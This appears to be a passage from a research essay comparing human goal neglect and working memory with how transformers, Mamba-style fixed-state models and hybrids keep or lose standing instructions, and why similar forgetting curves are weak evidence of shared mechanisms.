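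Poor storage can't explain these errors, because the same models could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, while people manage about seven. But the card test does not measure goal neglect, because no one told the models which rule was in force. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made it harder to use the feedback.

The evidence on fixed-state models comes from tests of memory for letters and facts. Gong's small state-space model became less accurate as it had to match letters further back, and Falcon Mamba recalled facts in the middle of a list less well when the facts all used the same verb. Neither test had one standing instruction compete with another. Old goals might interfere less in layers that use the delta rule than in people, because a new instruction can replace the old one instead of just outcompeting it.

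### Recovery after a cue

Many people who neglect a goal can follow it after a prompt. After the first block of Duncan's task, everyone had to repeat the rule about the signs. Half of the participants also had to report after each trial which sign they had seen, which side they had watched and whether they had been right. Seven of the 15 people who had ignored the sign then did the rest of the task correctly. The prompts worked better with the extra questions, but some people improved after only repeating the rule.

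Duncan also tested 41 people aged 60 to 70. Instead of answering questions, some saw large arrows pointing at the plus or minus sign. In the last block, the experimenter pointed out every mistake, and by the end every participant had followed the rule.

Reminders also helped the transformers in MMMT-IF and the fixed-state model VisualRWKV. But these reminders repeated the instruction, so they could work even if a fixed-state model had retained none of the original.

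Duncan's arrows drew attention to the sign without restating the rule. A comparable cue for a language model would be "Check that your reply follows all your instructions", placed after the email thread. If a Mamba model then replied in French, its state must still have held the rule. If it replied in French only after "Remember to answer in French", it might have forgotten the rule, or the general reminder might have been too weak to retrieve it.

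Lindqvist and Orvieto's results with altered facts suggest that cues could make a large difference in fixed-state models, but no one seems to have run a comparable test with a standing instruction in a purely recurrent model.

### Running states and key-value memory in the brain

Some theories describe human working memory as something like a recurrent state. In one, groups of neurons hold a memory by continuing to fire after the stimulus has gone. Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks proposed in 2008 that the connections between neurons can also hold a memory, because they stay stronger for a short time after being active. The neurons then needn't fire constantly, and an occasional burst of activity refreshes the memory.

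Irie and Gershman compare fixed-state models with the brain in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*. The grid of numbers in a linear-attention layer works like connections that change with every token. Writing to the grid strengthens the connection between each key entry and each value entry by the product of the two, much as a connection in the brain can strengthen when the neurons on both sides of it are active. Decay then weakens the layer's connections.

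Other researchers compare memory in the brain with attention. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) describe memory for past events, which depends on the hippocampus, as a key-value system. Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, use this idea to treat a transformer's cache as its record of events, which attention later retrieves. They also point out that attention has almost perfect access to the past, while human recall loses information.

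Linear attention also stores keys and values, so the key-value comparison does not favour transformers over fixed-state models. A brain has a limited number of connections, which makes it more like a fixed-state model. But people can remember events for weeks, through far more new experience than a 4,000-token email thread contains, and nothing suggests that a recurrent state could do the same.

Goal neglect raises a further problem for comparing a recurrent state to short-term memory in the brain. Duncan and colleagues argued in 2008 that the memory for task rules must be large and durable enough to hold a whole set of instructions for the length of a task. In their 2012 experiment, problem-solving ability was also more closely related to following new rules than to repeating digits. Mechanisms that hold a few items for seconds may therefore explain little about how people maintain instructions.

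Hybrid models resemble people in having both a running state and a lasting record, but their attention layers store exact keys and values, while human memory for events is incomplete and often wrong. Hybrids also have no obvious counterpart to the frontal lobes, where damage can leave people able to state a rule but not follow it.

### Why similar curves are weak evidence

A transformer can reproduce a human memory curve even though it stores text very differently from people. Pink and colleagues asked 97 people who had finished a detective novel within the past 30 days which of two 50-word passages from it came first. Their accuracy was close to chance when the passages were near each other and higher when they were far apart. Two Llama 3.1 models with the whole book in their context showed the same pattern, and the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy did not differ significantly from people's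 at any distance.

Pink and colleagues traced the models' answers to a signal for position in the text, which a single attention head retrieves from the cache. Shuffling the book in blocks of four sentences made no significant difference, so the models did not need the plot to work out the order. The researchers take this as support for the theory that people, too, recall when something happened by reinstating a signal for time. However, they identified the models' mechanism by examining and changing the models' internal activity, while their only evidence for the mechanism in people is the curve.

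Researchers can also change a model to fit human data. Vaidya and colleagues asked 100 people to predict words in passages that appeared two to four times in a row. On one passage, the correlation between GPT-2's accuracy and people's fell from 0.87 at the first reading to 0.24 at the second and 0.05 at the third, because GPT-2 copied the repeated passage almost perfectly and people did not. The researchers then added a power-law bias towards recent words to the attention heads in one layer. This reduced the difference from human accuracy by about 40% on questions they had not used to fit the bias. GPT-2 still had a complete record of the text, so the more human-like forgetting came entirely from how it read that record.

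Human-like recall in a fixed-state model can also depend on details with no clear human counterpart. Falcon Mamba recalls the beginning and end of a list best, as people do, but its recall became more even across the list when Airlangga and colleagues filled one layer's starting state with random numbers instead of zeros.

Interventions provide better evidence about mechanisms than forgetting curves do, because they can separate abilities that a curve measures together. Frontal damage can impair people's ability to follow a rule while leaving them able to state it. Researchers could look for a similar separation in Mamba by disabling a few heads at a time. Starting from copies of the same state, they could test whether the model can still name the language it is supposed to use and whether it replies in that language. If disabling some heads stopped the model from following the rule but not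 from stating it, and disabling others did the reverse, Mamba would have separate mechanisms for the two abilities. If both abilities always failed together, the way a fixed-state model loses instructions would look quite different from goal neglect, even if its forgetting curve closely matched the human one.
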